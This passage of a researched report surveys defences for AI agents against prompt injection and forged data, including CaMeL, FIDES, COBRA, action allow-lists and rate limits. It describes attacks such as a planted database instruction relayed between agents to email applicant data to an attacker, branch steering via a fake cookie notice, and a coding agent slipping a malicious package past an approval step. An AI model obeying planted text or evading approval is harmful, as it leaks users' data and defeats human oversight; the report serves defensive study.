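Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks an agent's program before it runs. One of their example policies requires approval from the incident response team before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. The system examines every path through the program, and if one disconnects a computer without approval, it returns that path to the planning model for correction. Checking in advance avoids running a long investigation that fails at its last step. However, the system can reject some safe programs because it simplifies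 loops. It also leaves checks on actual values until the program runs.

### The cost in completed tasks

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work agents still complete under CaMeL, using 112 tasks in which one agent delegates to four specialists. Adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

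*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a greater loss of usefulness on AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection. An adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, a rival design. CaMeL's developers might have got better results from their own set-up.

The main difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for results it has not seen. This is hardest when the agent works through a screen, where a pop-up or a changed layout can interrupt any step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that plans for computer tasks averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The paper's system retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

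Diagnosing a fault has the same problem, because an operations agent normally chooses each query after seeing the last result. A company could let one agent investigate freely with read-only access and have another make repairs under a fixed plan. But if the first agent writes the repair request in its own words, an attacker's text can pass to the second.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address as well. The coordinating agent handled this text safely as data, but included it in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the data to the attacker. The contact-form claim about the payment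 provider gained authority in the same way.

Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that includes a tool's output. Without CaMeL, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded across the five models. With CaMeL on each agent, the rate was 0.2%, and with multi-CaMeL it was zero. The extra separation lowered task completion by another 3.2 points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any of these defences, but the attacks were fixed in advance, so this doesn't show how it would do against an attacker who adapts.

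Some of these ideas are now in commercial software. In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, includes a system called FIDES. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and the labels follow the content through tool calls. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the model plan one action at a time and hides untrusted results from the model. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for its Copilot coding agent and for MCP. It is unclear how many companies use these features.

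Trust labels are hard to apply to logs because so many entries contain text from outsiders. Shah and Kathrotia point out that if an agent summarises a long conversation and gives the summary the lowest trust level found in that conversation, one untrusted record makes the whole summary untrusted. The agent then has to stop or ask for approval at almost every step. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

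### A fixed plan can take the wrong branch

These designs protect better against planted instructions than against false facts. In the database example, an attacker cannot add a downgrade, but they can write log text that makes the reading model wrongly answer "yes" when asked if the database has stopped. The program then restarts a working database, although the engineer authorised a restart only if it had stopped.

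Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and goes to the attacker's website, even though no instruction has changed.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues tested 74 versions of this attack. The attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% of the time against Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL, so a fixed plan gave almost no protection against attacks designed to exploit its branches. Foerster and colleagues had left out CaMeL's policies, which are hard to apply to mouse clicks because the same click can open a preview or submit a payment.

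Zingrillo and colleagues' defence, COBRA, gives each branch of an agent's plan a list of the websites, operations and values it may use. It writes these lists before reading any untrusted data and checks the agent's network requests instead of its clicks. If only untrusted data can show whether an action is authorised, COBRA prompts the user before finalising the plan. It blocked every attack in the benchmark and kept 97% of the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. But the same team designed both the defence and the benchmark, so tests by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

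COBRA does not check whether the condition for taking a branch is true, and it does not limit how often an agent repeats a permitted request. It would not have stopped the purchasing agent from acting on a false stock level, because the stock API was an authorised source and ordering more was a permitted action. A maximum order of 500 units would have reduced the mistake from 2,480 units to 500, even though the agent still relied on the false value.

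### A short list of permitted repairs

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model reads untrusted security logs but can propose only six kinds of action: block a network address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account, or run a script the company has prepared.

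The model supplies only the type of action and its target, such as the address to block. Ordinary software checks that the action is on the list of allowed actions and that the target has the right format. It then inserts the target into a command that engineers wrote in advance, and checks the finished command for forbidden programs and suspicious characters. The system also limits how many actions it takes at once and how soon it can repeat an action against the same target.

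None of these actions installs or downgrades software, so the repairs that AIOpsDoom recommended would be impossible unless the company had prepared a script for one of them.

The team simulated three attacks, which produced 54 alerts. A small model with 14 billion parameters proposed 41 actions.

| Simulated attack | Suitable response | What the model proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | Block the attacker's address | The right response, 36 times |
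| Opening a remote command line | Stop the attacker's process | The right action once, with the wrong target |
| Misusing a genuine account | Disable the account | Blocking the attacker's address, four times |

The system was in manual mode and carried out none of these actions. Koutidis and colleagues say its format check would have rejected the wrong target because it was not a process number. But a wrong number in the right format would have passed. The four address blocks were also permitted, but they would have left the stolen account active.

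The list therefore limits the kinds of damage an agent can do, but a permitted action can still be wrong. If an attacker forges log entries that show the shop's payment provider guessing passwords, the model may propose blocking the provider. The provider's address is in a valid format, so the proposal passes every check, the system blocks the address, and customers can no longer pay. A separate list of addresses the system must never block would prevent this particular mistake.

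The restrictions also rule out useful repairs, such as installing a security update or restoring an old configuration. Adding a filter in front of the model raised the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, which is too slow for decisions such as whether to let a user log in. The team suggests that the design would suit industrial plants but has not tested it on industrial equipment.

### Which checks does each level of authority need?

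Bilal and colleagues divide operations agents into four levels, with more checks as an agent gains authority.

| Level | What the agent may do | Checks required |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search records, summarise them and suggest queries | Cite sources, remove sensitive data, limit the number of requests |
| Analyst | Also run diagnostic queries and propose a cause | Record the evidence and rejected explanations, look for contradictions, hand over to a person when uncertain |
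| Planner-executor | Also propose changes and carry out approved kinds | Independent safety checks, approval, staged rollout, a rollback plan |
| Closed-loop controller | Act continuously within a narrow range | Continuous monitoring, automatic rollback, regular audits |

An agent that moves up a level needs the new checks before it gets the new permissions. Bilal and colleagues also suggest scoring each proposed change:

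risk = a × reach + b × novelty + c × (1 − test coverage)

Reach is an estimate of how much of the system the change could affect, novelty is how far the change differs from changes known to be safe, and test coverage is the share of the affected behaviour that the company's tests exercise. The company chooses the weights a, b and c, and the highest score at which an agent may act alone.

Suppose reach, novelty and test coverage each run from 0 to 1, and the weights are 0.4 for reach, 0.3 for novelty and 0.3 for missing coverage. Restarting one of ten identical servers might have a reach of 0.1, a novelty of 0 and full coverage, for a risk of 0.04. Downgrading the only database might have a reach of 1, a novelty of 0.8 and coverage of 0.2, for a risk of 0.4 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.88. With a limit of 0.3, the agent could restart the server but would need approval for the downgrade. The score doesn't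 depend on the agent's reason for the change, so a persuasive false diagnosis doesn't lower it.

Bilal and colleagues have not tested the levels and formula they propose. Of the 13 operational systems they reviewed, one was a copilot, seven were analysts and five could propose or make limited changes. None had been tested through the whole sequence of proposal, independent checking, execution and rollback, so the evidence is weakest for the agents that can do the most damage.

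### What a human approver can stop

A person may know facts that are missing from the pipeline's data, for example that the warehouse was full yesterday or that nobody has planned a database downgrade. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a vigilant user to catch many attacks on an email assistant, including attacks that send messages to the wrong recipient. Reviewing an email before it goes out also takes little effort for someone who asked for it and can read it on a screen.

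Approval works less well when the reviewer can't see the harm in the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a coding agent that must ask before it downloads software. The agent adds a reference to a malicious package in the code instead of asking to download it. When the code fails to run, the developer installs the missing package. With AIOpsDoom, the request may be an ordinary-looking downgrade with a convincing explanation.

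Frequent requests also wear reviewers down. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, the reviewer needs six hours and 40 minutes a day. Most requests will be harmless, so the reviewer learns that approving quickly is usually safe. In Koutidis and colleagues' tests, 36 of the 41 proposals were correct and nearly identical, and a tired reviewer could miss the other five in a sequence like that.

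A company can reduce this fatigue by asking only about important actions. If ten of the 200 requests would change a live system on the basis of untrusted data, checking those ten takes 20 minutes. Microsoft's researchers argue that labels can reduce the need for human intervention, because the software can allow actions that untrusted data has not influenced.

Reviewers also need more than the agent's explanation. Bilal and colleagues recommend showing them the exact change, the conditions it depends on, the results of independent checks, the plan for a limited trial, the signs that should trigger a rollback, and links to the original evidence.

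### Limiting how fast the autoscaler can act

Limits on the rate and size of changes reduce harm even when nobody recognises the data as false. With ten servers running at 50% load, the forged reading of 10% led the autoscaler to keep only two. If the owner limits capacity cuts to 20% per step, the first step removes two servers instead of eight.

| Step | Servers left | Real load on each |
|---|---|---|
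| Start | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 8 | 63% |
| 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 | 4 | 125% |
| 4 | 3 | 167% |
| 5 | 2 | 250% |

The cap only delays the overload, which still happens at the third step if the false reading continues. If the steps are 15 seconds apart, that is 30 seconds after the first cut, too soon for most people to respond. Spacing the steps five minutes apart would give the owner ten minutes. A minimum of six servers would prevent the overload as long as demand stays the same.

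Kubernetes also waits before removing servers by default. Its autoscaler reduces the number only to the highest total it has calculated in the past five minutes, so a single false low reading has no effect. An attacker would have to keep the reading low for the whole period.

The same cap also slows justified cuts. If demand really falls to a fifth of its previous level, two servers are enough, but with five-minute steps the autoscaler reaches two servers only 20 minutes after its first cut. The extra servers use 65 server-minutes in total, which costs little.

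A 20% cap on increases would do more harm. If the load really rises to 200%, the shop needs 40 servers, but the cap would let the total grow only from 10 to 12, 15, 18, 22, 27, 33 and finally 40. With five-minute steps, the servers would stay overloaded for 15 minutes after the first increase and reach the target load after 30. The owner might instead add servers quickly, up to a fixed maximum, and remove them slowly. A forged high reading could still waste money on unneeded servers, but only up to that maximum.

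### Staged rollout, rollback and safe defaults

Staged rollout applies the same idea to changes in software and settings. A company tries a change on a few machines and watches for problems before extending it to more. This precaution might have contained Cloudflare's outage.

The trial has to check for security problems as well as errors, because an attacker like the one in AIOpsDoom can stop the errors at will. Bilal and colleagues add that a network change can be safe once complete but unsafe halfway through, for example if some devices follow new routes while others still follow old ones. The checks therefore need to cover each stage of the change.

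Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. Shah and Kathrotia note that removing an agent's mistake from its conversation does not undo a file it wrote or a request it sent. In research they cite, saved copies of the system restored local files where rewinding the conversation had failed. But restoring a saved copy cannot unsend an email or make a stolen password secret again. Similarly, reinstalling the newer version of a downgraded database fixes the flaw but does not remove an intruder who has already used it to get in.

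It is better to delay actions that cannot be undone. Shah and Kathrotia cite a system that reduced irreversible mistakes by holding external actions in a queue and checking them before they took effect. A shop could similarly hold unusually large stock orders for an hour, though this would sometimes delay stock it urgently needs.

A safe default is what the system does when data is missing, contradictory or outside its expected range. An autoscaler can keep its current number of servers, and a program that receives a faulty configuration can keep using the last one that worked. The right default depends on the equipment. Stopping the pump that fills a water tank prevents an overflow, but stopping a cooling pump could destroy the machine it cools.

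### Official guidance

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. The list also includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. To prevent this, OWASP recommends narrow tools instead of open-ended ones such as a command line, minimal permissions, human approval for high-impact actions, and authorisation checks in the systems that the agent calls. It also suggests rate limits and monitoring to reduce the damage when these measures fail.

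According to Koutidis and colleagues, NIST's guide to operational technology and the international IEC 62443 standards both restrict automated responses in industrial systems to a limited set of actions. They say NIST's guide also requires operators to vet those actions first. These rules were not written for language models, but they suit agents because they do not depend on how the software reached its decision.

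David C's advice for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, to plan for the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools, is similar.

Official bodies therefore largely agree on limiting permissions, placing controls outside the model and requiring human approval for serious actions. This agreement is not evidence of how well the measures work together. Bilal and colleagues point out that a standard that sets a requirement cannot establish that meeting it works.
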